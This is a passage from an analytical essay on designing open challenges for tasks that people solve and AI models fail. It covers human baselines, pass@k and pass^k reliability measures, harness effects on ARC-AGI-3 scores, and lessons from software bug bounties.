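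### First attempt or best attempt

ARC Prize counts only a person's first run at a game, because ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure how fast people learn and a second run would partly measure memory. It therefore couldn't use the cheapest source of data, people playing the public games online. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains that a logged-in player might have played the same game anonymously before, so a recorded first run might not have been the first. ARC Prize paid for controlled testing instead.

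Even so, people in the study weren't complete beginners for most of their session. They averaged about nine games each, and by the ninth they knew the controls and had a fair idea of what such games require. People in ActiveVision also got practice, since each person saw five examples of each kind of task, while the models received every item as a separate message. A person could settle on a method for tracing ropes on the first picture and use it on the next four. This advantage is small compared with the gap of 85 percentage points, but it could matter when scores are close. Organisers can remove it by showing each person only one task of each kind, or by giving the model the earlier examples too.

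People and models should get the same number of attempts at each question. ARC-AGI-2 gave both two attempts, partly because some of its puzzles are deliberately ambiguous.

### The dispute over the ARC-AGI-3 baseline

ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans. A model's score on each level is a human baseline number of moves divided by the model's number, squared, so extra moves lower the score sharply. ARC Prize first took the baseline from the second-best player. If that player finished a level in 40 moves and a more typical player finished it in 60, the typical player would score (40/60)², or 44%, despite solving the level.

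ARC Prize later moved the baseline to the median player, citing the role of luck. In at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could put the lowest number of moves out of reach, so anyone who chose wrongly was sure to lose points against a very tight baseline. At the same time, ARC Prize raised the maximum score per level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level wouldn't pull a player who beat the baseline on nearly all the others below 100% overall. ARC Prize estimated that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point.

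The new baseline is still demanding, because the median covers only people who completed the level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* specifies the upper median, which is third place if four or five people complete a level and, by the same rule, second place if two or three do. In five of the 25 public games, no more than three people completed the last level, so the baseline there is the second-best player, as before. The last level also carries the most weight in a game's score.

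momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, a forum post written after the change, objected that the baseline ignores everyone who failed, and called the headline comparison of 100% for humans with under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the researchers had picked the analysis that gave the result they wanted. From the published graphs, momom2 put the average human score somewhere between 40% and 80%. That is a rough estimate, and the accusation is too strong, since ARC Prize states its rules openly and has released the human results for the public games. But the two percentages do measure different things. The 100% is the share of games that at least two people completed, and the figure for AI is a score for efficiency.

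A demanding human baseline makes a model's success more convincing but its failure less convincing. ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. The comparison left out everyone who got stuck, so it understated the model's lead over a typical member of the public. A model that fell slightly short of the same baseline might still have beaten most people. Organisers of an open challenge are looking for tasks that models fail, so they need to know how typical people do. If they drew their baseline from the best few, they would accept tasks that most people fail too.

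### Measuring the gap between people and models

A task can be hard for AI simply because it is hard for everyone. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, proposed a measure called AdvScore that gives a question credit only if people do better on it than models. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. The chance of a correct answer is

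σ(γ(β − θ)),

where β is the person's or model's skill, θ is the question's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The remaining term, γ, is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Everyone has about the same chance on a question with γ near zero, which often means that the question is badly written.

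AdvScore for one question is then

μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ).

Here μ is the estimated chance that a skilled person answers correctly minus the chance that a skilled model does. "Skilled" means above the average of their own group. The term δ measures how much the chances of a correct answer vary among the most skilled people, and a large δ lowers the score because the question may be ambiguous. The term κ runs from 0 to 1 and rewards questions that separate strong test-takers from weak ones. A dataset's score is the average over its questions, and a positive score means that people are ahead.

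Sung and colleagues applied the measure to four question sets meant to be hard for models, including their own, AdvQA. They used 9,347 human answers and ten models, the newest from 2024.

| Collection | Gap between people and models (μ) | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | −0.21 |

Models did better than people in two of the four collections. One Bamboogle question asks who directed the highest-grossing film. GPT-4 answered James Cameron, which the collection counts as correct, and the person whose answer the paper prints did not know. Both collections had been easier for models since 2022, and TrickMe, which had the highest score in 2020, lost most of its lead over the next four years. Organisers can keep a human baseline for years, but they have to repeat the comparison for every new model.

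AdvScore has limits as a test for an open challenge. A gap of 0.17 could mean that people are right 95% of the time and models 78%, or that people are right 30% of the time and models 13%, and only the first would show that people can do the task. The people who answered AdvQA included eight teams of trivia experts, each with three or four members. Disagreement among experts lowers a question's score by at most a third, because δ cannot exceed 0.5. A question with a disputed answer can still score well, so organisers have to check for wrong answer keys separately.

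### What to publish about the people

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, includes a short checklist for human baselines that works for any subject. It asks developers to report:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the testers recruited them
- how well they did, and how their test differed from the AI's
- why the testers chose their summary figure, if it is neither the mean nor the measure used for the model
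- the conditions of the test, including what resources people could use

Even the first item needs care, since *ARC-AGI-3* counts 486 participants in its human study but ARC Prize's page about the data counts 458. The third item addresses the dispute over the median, which leaves out everyone who failed. Readers who know this can take it into account.

For the sign question, an entry that follows the checklist might state that the organisers recruited 40 adults through a survey company, paid each a flat $3, showed each one a sign they had never seen, and gave them five minutes with pen and paper but no internet. The model received the same text and also had one attempt. If 38 of the 40 answered correctly, the entry would report 95%, with an interval from 83% to 99%. That is enough to say that most adults can solve it, but not quite enough to say that nine out of ten can, because the interval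 extends below 90%.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers without a human baseline explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of comparison, such as expert judgement. An open challenge can't make this exception for the tasks it accepts, because without evidence that people can solve a task, a model's failure might only mean that the task is too hard for anyone.

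## Show that the AI fails, and how it was run

A single wrong answer shows that a model can fail, but not how often it fails or whether it would fail if it were run differently. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer the OPEN ALL NIGHT question with green, red, red on one attempt and green, blue, red on another. The answer can also depend on how long the model has to think, whether it can use tools, and what harness connects it to the task. Organisers therefore need repeated attempts and a full description of the set-up before they accept a submission as a counterexample.

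### Repeated attempts

Two measures summarise what happens when someone asks a model the same question k times. pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k answers is right, and pass^k is the chance that all of them are. If the model has the same probability *p* of answering correctly each time, and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k.

A model that reads the sign correctly on 80% of attempts has a 99.8% chance of being right at least once in four attempts (pass@4) and a 41% chance of being right all four times (pass^4). To keep the attempts independent, testers should start a new conversation each time, because a model that can see its earlier answer may repeat it.

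For a set of questions, researchers calculate each measure for each question, then average the results. Suppose a consistent model always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong, while an erratic model has a 50% chance of getting each question right.

| | One attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent model | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic model | 50% | 94% | 6% |

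Organisers who asked each question only once couldn't tell these models apart. But the consistent model seems unable to answer half of the questions, while the erratic one can answer each of them on some attempts.

Testers don't know *p*, so they ask each question n times and count the right answers, c. They then work out what would happen if they drew k of those n attempts at random. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, the estimates are

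pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

According to Faisal, DeepMind asked each question in Humanity's First Exam six times and reported scores for four attempts. A model that gets a question right five times out of six has a pass@4 of 100% but a pass^4 of 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four attempts leave out the mistake.

A high pass@k can overstate what a model can do. The sign question has 27 possible answers, so random guessing has a pass@4 of 14% and a pass@100 of 98%. *Blind Spots* (2026), a paper on small language models, describes repeated sampling as making several attempts and selecting one as the solution. A user without the answer key may select a wrong attempt, but pass@k still counts a success if any attempt was right. Taking the most common answer sometimes solves this. If a model is right 70% of the time, more than half of its answers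 will be right in about 98% of batches of 25 attempts. But if it's right 25% of the time and gives the same wrong answer on every other attempt, the most common answer will nearly always be wrong.

In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), 19 models tried 467 tasks that each require a long chain of requests to other software, with five attempts per task. Depending on the model, 85.4% to 92.3% of tasks were solved at least once (pass@5), and 42.2% to 86.1% were solved on all five attempts (pass^5). The model with the highest pass@5, deepseek-v4-flash, had only an average drop between the two scores. Even the weakest model solved most tasks at least once, so the benchmark contains few tasks that AI cannot do, but many that it does inconsistently.

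### Humanity's First Exam

DeepMind applied both measures to easy questions. Its staff wrote the original questions in May and June 2026, after sorting everyday AI failures into 23 narrow skills. Each question had to test only one skill, so that a wrong answer would show what had gone wrong. At least one of five models (two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI) also had to get the question wrong.

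Besides Shock Value, reviewers required what Kelly and colleagues call Simplicity and Relatability: the task and the mistake had to be easy to explain, and people had to be able to solve the task with common sense or perception alone. This left 321 original questions. The finished exam uses 136 of them, covering 20 skills. Each original has three variations, which form a family with it and change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Counting the variations, 316 questions include pictures and 228 are text only. Thirteen families, for example, test whether a model can obey a strict instruction about what to leave out or how to format its answer, and eight test whether it can manipulate symbols by rule while ignoring their meaning.

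DeepMind ran 18 models on the exam without web search, code or a system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's question). Its main measure, family pass^4, is the share of families in which a model gets all 16 answers right.

On the strict measure, the five best models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the lowest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. The lenient measure, family pass@4, barely separates the top models. The five best all scored 100% on it, and *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the top twelve all scored between 99.3% and 100%.

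DeepMind calculated its confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing whole families of questions at random instead of single questions, because a model that fails one question in a family is more likely to fail the others. With only 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a margin of error of roughly four or five percentage points, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

The exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models. The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the top five models' 96% to 98%. The comparison is loose because the human figure comes from the original questions, while the models' figures include the variations. If a person has a 90.8% chance of answering correctly each time and their mistakes are independent, they'd give 16 right answers in a row only 21% of the time. People's mistakes probably aren't independent, so the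 true figure could be much higher. To find out, organisers who score a model on 16 answers would have to ask people 16 times too.

### Whether the errors cluster

If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will answer a question correctly four times in a row with probability 0.97^4, or 0.89, and get all 16 answers in a family right with probability 0.97^16, or 0.61. The top five models averaged 0.858, well above 0.61, so their errors must be concentrated in fewer families than independent errors would be. If the errors were as concentrated as possible, with every answer wrong in 3% of families and every answer right in the rest, the score would be 0.97. The measured average is closer to 0.97 than to 0.61.

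The clustering is easier to see in Astra's results. Astra got 97.8% of single attempts right, so its family score would be about 70% if its errors were independent, but it scored 92.4%. With 16 answers in each family, an error rate of 2.2% means an average of 0.35 wrong answers per family. Only 7.6% of families contained any wrong answers, so those families averaged between four and five each.

There are at least two ways to get four or five wrong answers in a family. Astra might fail one of the four questions every time and get the others right, which would suggest that it can't answer that question. Or it might fail each question a little over a quarter of the time, in which case it can answer all of them but not reliably. The 100% score on family pass@4 doesn't necessarily rule out the first case, because Faisal describes that measure as solving a family at least once, which could mean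 two things. If one right answer anywhere in the family is enough, a model can score 100% while failing some questions on every attempt. If the model has to answer each of the four questions correctly at least once, 100% means that it can answer every question on the exam. To avoid this ambiguity, organisers should publish the number of right and wrong answers for every question.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports how often a Sonnet model passed each of 87 tasks in five runs. The model passed 12 tasks every time, another 12 only some of the time, and the remaining 63 never. It succeeded on 19.3% of individual runs. If every run had an independent 19.3% chance of success, the model would almost never have passed a task all five times, yet it did so on 13.8% of tasks. For an open challenge, the 63 tasks it never passed are possible evidence that the model can't do something,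 while the 12 it passed some of the time show only that it is unreliable.

Even five failures in five attempts are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts will fail 20 times in a row 36% of the time, but will fail 100 times in a row less than 1% of the time. A submitter claiming that a model can't do a task therefore needs to run many attempts and vary the prompt, because a confusing prompt could cause every failure.

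It takes much less evidence to show that a model is unreliable, and unreliability can matter a lot in practice. If an automated job has 23 steps, each with an independent 97% chance of going right, the job will fail slightly more often than it succeeds. A company deciding whether to let a model run that job unsupervised should care about the failures on DeepMind's exam, even if the model is capable of answering every question.

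### Errors of perception

Visual errors made up 73% of all wrong answers on the exam, and most were of two kinds. Rojas reports that misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for another 23%. Pictures appear in 58% of the questions, so a question with a picture led, on average, to about twice as many wrong answers as one without.

Kelly and colleagues report that extra reasoning time improved visual scores far less than it improved scores on text and symbols. A plausible explanation is that the model has already misread the picture when it begins to reason. If it misreads a white letter as yellow, it will still give the wrong colour however many times it checks the order of the words.

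Tools might help more than time. A model that can write code could crop the picture and measure the colour of each letter. On the ActiveVision pictures, the best agent with image-processing code scored nearly five times as high as the best model without tools. DeepMind left out tools and harnesses so that the results would reflect the model alone. That is sensible for comparing models, but a failure on the exam doesn't show that an AI system with ordinary software would fail too.

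### How the harness changed the ARC-AGI-3 scores

The harness matters even more in a task with many steps, because it determines what the model can remember from one step to the next. ARC-AGI-3 was the clearest example in 2026. Its scores come from different sets of games, which people often mix up. Anyone can play the 25 public games and adjust a harness until it does well on them. ARC Prize doesn't publish the semi-private games, but it has to send them to AI companies' servers when it tests their models. The table lists scores on the two sets separately.

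| Month in 2026 | Model | Harness | Public games | Semi-private games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best verified model | ARC Prize's | – | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's | 13.3% | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's | 38.3% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Schema | 95.4% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Schema | 99.0% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Standard | – | 62.7% |
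| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | – | 99.9% |

OpenAI was puzzled by Sol's low scores in July and looked at how ARC Prize's harness ran the model. It found two causes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its past moves and some short notes but not the plan behind them, and had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

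OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and compressed the older history instead of deleting it. With this harness, Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled, from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. Comparing the new score with the 7.8% from the semi-private games would make the increase look fivefold, but those are different games.

The game cd82 shows how the choice of harness could affect the result of an open challenge. Most of the people who tried it in ARC Prize's study completed every level. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six with OpenAI's harness. If someone had submitted cd82 as a task that people can do and AI can't, the submission would have been valid for models run with ARC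 Prize's harness, but the claim that AI can't play the game would have been wrong.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Schema harness, which went further by giving the model a method. The model receives only a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a list of permitted moves. Schema has it decide which parts of the grid are objects, write the rules of the game as a computer program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan. When a prediction fails, the model revises the program.

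With Schema, Sol scored 95.4% on the public games, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 99.0%. Zeng and colleagues didn't change the models, but they reran any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. For the reruns, they replaced Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 or gave Sol a higher reasoning setting. This is a reasonable way to find out what AI systems can do, but it's more generous than counting a single attempt at each game, and ARC Prize counted only the first attempt when it scored people.

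ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September on the semi-private games, using two harnesses of its own choosing. The Standard harness kept only Astra's notes, while the Provider Adapter also kept its reasoning and compressed long conversations, much as OpenAI's harness had done in July. The scores at different levels of reasoning effort, with the cost of each run, were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
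|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

At medium reasoning effort, the choice of harness changed Astra's score by 60 percentage points. Higher effort raised the score by up to 24 points with the Standard harness, but it made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter, because Astra already scored above 98% there at medium effort. Higher effort also made the runs cheaper, since Astra needed fewer moves to finish a game.

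The best model scored about half a percent on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, but within nine months the benchmark was no longer evidence of a task that AI can't do. By December 4, when ARC Prize released the results of its 2026 competitions, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a provider adapter. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source program that can run offline. In the competition for the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

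### Which harness is fair

According to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI highlighted the 99.9% score in its announcement, while ARC Prize recorded both scores. Critics, including Constantin (2026) in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, thought the lower score was the better measure of the model.

The case for a common harness is that it treats all models alike. If each company uses its own, a higher score may reflect a better harness, and nobody can tell how much the model contributed. Outsiders also can't read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter carries from one request to the next, so they have to trust that it contains only the model's own work. If a company can try many harnesses and publish the best result, its score will partly reflect luck.

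A common harness may, however, suit some models better than others. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 17 engineering programming tasks with two harnesses, SimpleAgent and OpenHands. SimpleAgent gave a higher pass@3 for five of the six models but a higher pass^3 for only three. Either harness, used as the common one, would have put some models at a disadvantage.

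A harness that discards a model's reasoning also makes the comparison with people odd. Someone playing an unfamiliar game remembers why they made their last move. If they forgot after every move and had only a few notes, they would probably play much worse, and we wouldn't treat their score as a measure of what people can do.

Constantin's title overstates the harness's contribution. Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier for people than the private ones, with an OpenAI harness that kept its reasoning and compressed its history. Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games with a harness that did the same two things, so most of the difference must come from the model. Schema's contribution is harder to judge, because its designers decided that writing the rules as a program was a good way to play, and a person or a better model might have had to discover that.

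The right harness depends on the claim. To compare two models, organisers should run both in the same harness, and preferably repeat the comparison with a second one. To measure a product's reliability, they should run it the way its users do. But if the claim is that AI can't do something that people can, they should use the best harness available, since one success would refute it. By that standard, the relevant figure for Astra was 99.9%.

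The "best available" harness still needs limits, or somebody could write one that contains the answers. Organisers could require that designers finish the harness before they see the task, include nothing specific to that task, and let other people obtain and run it. They could also publish each provisional counterexample and give everyone, including the company that made the model, two weeks to find a way of running the model that solves the task. A counterexample that survived would be much more convincing than one tested only with the organisers' own harness.

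### What a submission must state

Another person should be able to repeat the test from the submission alone. That requires six pieces of information:

- The exact model version, and whether the submitter used a chat app or the company's programming interface. Apps may add hidden instructions or switch between models.
- The settings, above all the reasoning effort. Astra's score with the Standard harness depended heavily on it.
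- The tools and the harness, including what the harness keeps and deletes between steps.
- The full text of every prompt, with the original image files if there are any. A screenshot may have lower resolution than the picture that the model received.
- The number of attempts and all of the answers, including the right ones.
- The date of each attempt.

The date matters because a company can change a model without changing its name. *FIRE* (2026), a study of AI agents, identified its models by the provider's route to them rather than by a fixed version. Its researchers therefore couldn't check whether the models changed in any important way during testing, and had to assume they didn't. They also made only two attempts at each task, with one harness and one level of reasoning effort, and they state these limits with their results. An entrant who can't name a fixed version can run the question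 again on several days and report each day's answers.

For the sign question, a submission might state that the entrant tested a named version of a model through its API on December 3, 2026, at high reasoning effort, with no tools and no system prompt. The entrant asked the question as worded in the submission in 20 new conversations and got seven wrong answers. The estimated error rate is then 35%, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 59%. If the model also answered correctly 20 times out of 20 when allowed to write code, the submission would show that it can read the sign but is unreliable without tools.

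## Recruit searchers and set the reward

A good submission can take hours of work. The entrant has to think of a task, ask a model the same question 20 times, keep all the answers and perhaps try the task on a few friends. Most ideas have to be dropped because the model solves the task. The reward and the rules determine who thinks this is worth doing, and therefore which model failures a search is likely to find.

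### Two contests and their terms

DeepMind's contest, which offers $50,000 in merchandise, was still open on December 5, 2026, so it had no results. Rojas reports that winning entries should help shape later versions of Humanity's First Exam.

Organisers of a similar search for everyday questions that models get wrong have to specify which models count, how many wrong answers make a failure, and who decides whether people can solve the task. The requirements that Kelly and colleagues set for the exam's original questions would be a good start, since they specify five models, four attempts on each and one skill per question. Shock Value would be harder to apply to entries from the public, because two judges could easily disagree about whether a mistake is absurd. Small organisers can use Kaggle too, where anyone can run a hackathon with prizes of up to $10,000, according to Google's *Now anyone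 can host a global AI challenge*.

A much smaller contest shows how hard it is to write the definition. In November 2025 a user of Manifold offered 5,000 mana, the site's play money, for the best puzzle that people can solve and machines can't. Manifold's *What is the best "Human-solvable, machine-hard puzzle"* (2025) lists four requirements. The puzzle had to take a person at least ten hours but be solvable by an average ten-year-old. A machine had to fail, or take about ten times as long as a person. Checking a solution could take five minutes at most. The puzzles also had to be easy to produce in large numbers, because the organiser wanted to use them as proof that a person had done ten hours of work.

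Over the next four days the organiser added to or clarified the rules 14 times, often in reply to a particular proposal. When someone suggested filming yourself doing a task for ten hours, the organiser ruled out puzzles that are hard mainly for physical reasons. After another entrant mixed three songs, each slowed down or sped up, and asked for their names, the organiser reminded people about the ten-year-old. Someone else proposed cutting a photo into a 100-by-100 grid and scrambling the pieces, and people were soon discussing a program that could reassemble it.

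One new rule limited the machine to a single graphics card costing less than $1,000. The strongest commercial models need far more hardware, so a puzzle could win even if those models solve it easily. A win would therefore show only the limits of AI that can run on a home computer.

Changing the rules midway is unfair to people who have already done the work, and it makes it harder to tell what the contest tested. Organisers can find many gaps in the rules in advance by showing a draft to a few people and offering a small prize for the silliest entry that the rules would allow.

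### What software companies pay for

Bug bounties have run for much longer and produced better data. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared three years of bounties for Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox browsers.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid | about $580,000 | about $570,000 |
| Number of bounties | 501 | 190 |
| Average bounty | about $1,160 | $3,000 |
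| Share of fixed security flaws that came from the bounty | 28% | 24% |

Google's bug bounties brought in over two and a half times as many reports as Mozilla's for almost the same money. Mozilla paid a flat $3,000 for each flaw, while Google paid from $500 to $10,000, according to Infopackets' *Google, Mozilla Save Cash with Bug Bounty Programs*. The chance of a large payment may have attracted people who were then content with a small one. But Firefox had far more of the most serious flaws, and Google's smaller bounties may have paid for less serious ones, so Google's range of payments probably explains only part of the gap.

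Outsiders found only about a quarter of the flaws that each company fixed, so the organisers of an open challenge should have their own staff search too.

Most people who received bounties received only one, and few could have lived on what they earned. A bounty program therefore depends on many people who each find something once.

### New people find what old ones miss

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern in 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website that runs bounties for many organisations. Each person could expect to find only a limited number of bugs in any one programme, but when a programme had twice as many participants, they typically found more than twice as many bugs in total. Programmes with more bugs or better pay probably attract more people, so the extra participants may not account for all of the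 difference.

In the model that Maillart and colleagues use, a person's chance of reaching each further find is their chance of reaching the previous one multiplied by a constant, β, which is less than 1. If β is 0.5, someone who has found one bug has a 50% chance of finding a second and a 25% chance of finding a third, and will find two in all on average. Ten such people would find an average of 20 different bugs between them, or fewer if some find the same ones.

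The expected payment for the next bug is the chance of finding it multiplied by the reward. If β is 0.5, the reward has to double with each bug to keep the expected payment constant, so someone who earned $100 for their first bug would need an offer of $1,600 for their fifth. Rewards on HackerOne rose for later bugs, but not by enough to make up for the falling chance of finding them, and people moved on to newer programmes.

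Maillart and colleagues favour an older explanation, that each tester brings slightly different skills and habits of mind and so puts the software into situations nobody else would have tried. This should apply even more strongly to everyday questions. A person who has run out of ideas about coloured signs may have little left to try, while a piano teacher or a bus driver would ask about things that had never occurred to the first person. Organisers will probably learn more by advertising to people in another line of work than by urging the same entrants to keep going.

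Most of the HackerOne programmes had a burst of reports within weeks of opening. The rate then fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch, so the rate after a year is still about a third of the rate after four weeks. A three-week contest like DeepMind's benefits from the early burst but closes while people could still find more. Organisers could reopen it a few months later and invite different groups.

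A fall in reports can be misleading. Mingyi Zhao, Jens Grossklags and Peng Liu studied HackerOne and a Chinese platform, Wooyun, in 2015, and found that reports were declining at a considerable number of organisations. The software may have become safer, or the searchers may have left. Similarly, if entries to an AI challenge stop in the second month, people may just have got bored.

Zhao and colleagues also found that organisations offering more money received more reports. The effect seems small, though. Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed private data from HackerOne, using statistical methods meant to separate cause from correlation. According to Agyemang's summary, the median elasticity of supply was between 0.1 and 0.2, so doubling the reward brings in only about 7% to 15% more valid reports. If the elasticity were 0.2 at every reward level, an organiser would have to pay 32 times as much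 to double the number of reports.

These figures describe people with rare skills who can choose among many bounties. Almost anyone can write an everyday question, so a higher reward might attract more new people to an AI challenge than it does in security. Organisers with spare money should still consider spending it on publicity first.

A software company also fixes a bug once and stops paying for it, whereas one weakness in a model can produce any number of failures. An entrant who discovers that a model misreads coloured letters could submit 500 signs that contain them. Organisers should pay in full for the first example of each kind and very little for the rest.

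Organizers could also raise the reward over time until somebody claims it. Maillart and colleagues describe a proposal by the security researcher Andy Ozment in which the reward at time t is R₀ + εt, where R₀ is the starting reward and ε is the amount added per unit of time. Only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. If the reward starts at $500 and rises by $100 each week, it reaches $1,500 after ten weeks. Someone who already knows of a failure might wait for a larger reward, but they risk losing it to someone who reports the failure first. In an AI challenge, they also risk that a new model will be released that gets the question right.

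### Why an unclaimed prize proves little

In 1998 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier published an essay against a popular advertising tactic. Companies offered a prize to anyone who could break their encryption, then cited the unclaimed prize as evidence of security. Schneier imagined offering $10,000 to the first person to break into his house and steal a book. If nobody did, that wouldn't show the house was secure, because capable burglars might not have heard about the contest or might have been busy. A thief might also have forged the deeds and taken the whole house, which wouldn't have won the prize.

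Schneier also calculated that, at $125 an hour, a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks of a competent codebreaker's work, which he thought was too little time to examine a product properly. The expert might also find nothing or finish second. A 5% chance of winning $10,000 is worth $500 on average, or four hours' pay. Good codebreakers therefore had little reason to enter, and the people who did enter may all have tried the same things.

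The same argument applies to AI. People who test models for a living are among the most likely to know what a model can't do, and merchandise probably won't tempt many of them. A contest's rules can also exclude a model's real weaknesses. Most of the mistakes on DeepMind's exam came from misreading pictures, so a contest that accepted only written questions would have excluded them. If nobody won such a contest, that would be weak evidence that AI can do everything people can do at a screen.

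Schneier did approve of some contests, including one that offered prizes for factoring large numbers. He argued that researchers already wanted to do this work and the prizes only drew attention to it. The same may be true of looking for an AI system's silly mistakes, which thousands of people do for fun. A modest prize could be enough to get them to write down what they find. Getting people to contribute harder tasks takes other incentives, which is presumably why Humanity's Last Exam offered experts co-authorship of its paper as well as a share of $500,000.

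Organizers can attract skilled searchers by paying them for their time. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) discusses three proposals for keeping good bug hunters: admit people by invitation only, raise the price with each valid report, and give grants to talented researchers even if they find nothing. Trail of Bits, which sells security audits, objects that this approach is hardly different from hiring a consulting firm, and that newcomers can't earn an invitation without a chance to build a reputation.

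Giving testers grants resembles hiring a firm, which is an advantage for an AI challenge because a null result is more convincing if competent people definitely looked. An organiser with $50,000 could guarantee 200 hours of skilled work by paying ten experienced testers $125 an hour for 20 hours each, which costs $25,000. The rest could fund prizes open to everyone, which would bring variety, and checks that people can solve the winning tasks.

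### A prize that the maker judges

In 1997 Daniel J. Bernstein offered $500 to the first person to publish a verifiable security hole in the latest version of qmail, a program he wrote to handle email on servers. His terms excluded faults in other software, such as the operating system, and attacks that merely overload the program.

In 2005 the security researcher Georgi Guninski reported that qmail could miscount very large amounts of data on newer 64-bit computers, and that an attacker might use this to take control. Bernstein rejected the claim, replying that nobody gives gigabytes of memory to each copy of the part of qmail that receives messages, so the counts could never get that large. Two years later he wrote that no one had found a security hole in qmail in ten years, and he doubled the prize to $1,000.

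In 2020 the security company Qualys published a working attack based on one of Guninski's flaws. As Bernstein had said, the usual installations limited the memory of the part of qmail that receives messages, but the part that delivers messages to local users had no limit by default. Qualys exploited the delivery part to run its own commands on a server with a standard qmail package. Bernstein answered that he ran every part of qmail with a memory limit and recommended that others do the same.

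The offer didn't say clearly enough how a server had to be set up for an attack to count, so both sides had a reasonable argument. Guninski had found a real flaw but hadn't shown that it worked on an ordinary server. Bernstein had good reasons to think it wouldn't, but he was wrong about the default installation. The flaw stayed in the program for 15 years, and anyone who took the unclaimed prize as proof of security was mistaken.

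A similar dispute could arise over an AI model. An entrant might show that the model fails on a photo of a sign uploaded from a phone, and the company might reply that nobody should use such a low-resolution image. Organisers can prevent this by defining ordinary use in advance and letting someone other than the model's maker decide unclear cases. They should also keep rejected entries and retest them when circumstances change.

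### Floods of bad entries

A reward can also attract far more entries than anyone can check. The bug bounty for curl, an open-source program that transfers data over the internet, ran from 2019 until the end of January 2026 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. According to curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, more than 15% of reports were real in earlier years, but less than 5% were in 2025. Many of the others sounded plausible, but people had produced them with AI and apparently hadn't checked them. If each report took an hour to check, the volunteers who maintain curl would have spent about 20 hours for each real flaw.

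Stenberg ended the payments to remove the incentive for careless reports, but the project still accepted unpaid ones. By spring 2026, he said the worthless reports had largely stopped. He was instead spending hours a day on a large number of good reports, most of them written with the help of AI. Ending the bounty may have helped, but AI tools had also become better at finding flaws, so it's impossible to say how much of the improvement came from ending the bounty.

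An AI challenge is even more exposed to this problem, because an entry can be as short as one sentence and the organisers have to find people to try it. They could ask entrants for a deposit, or accept entries only from people with a good record. But both would keep out newcomers, and most people who earned a bounty for Chrome or Firefox earned only one. It might be better to let each person have up to three entries under review at a time, with no limit on the total. This would slow down someone submitting 500 careless questions without much delay for someone who has one good question.

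### When searchers use AI

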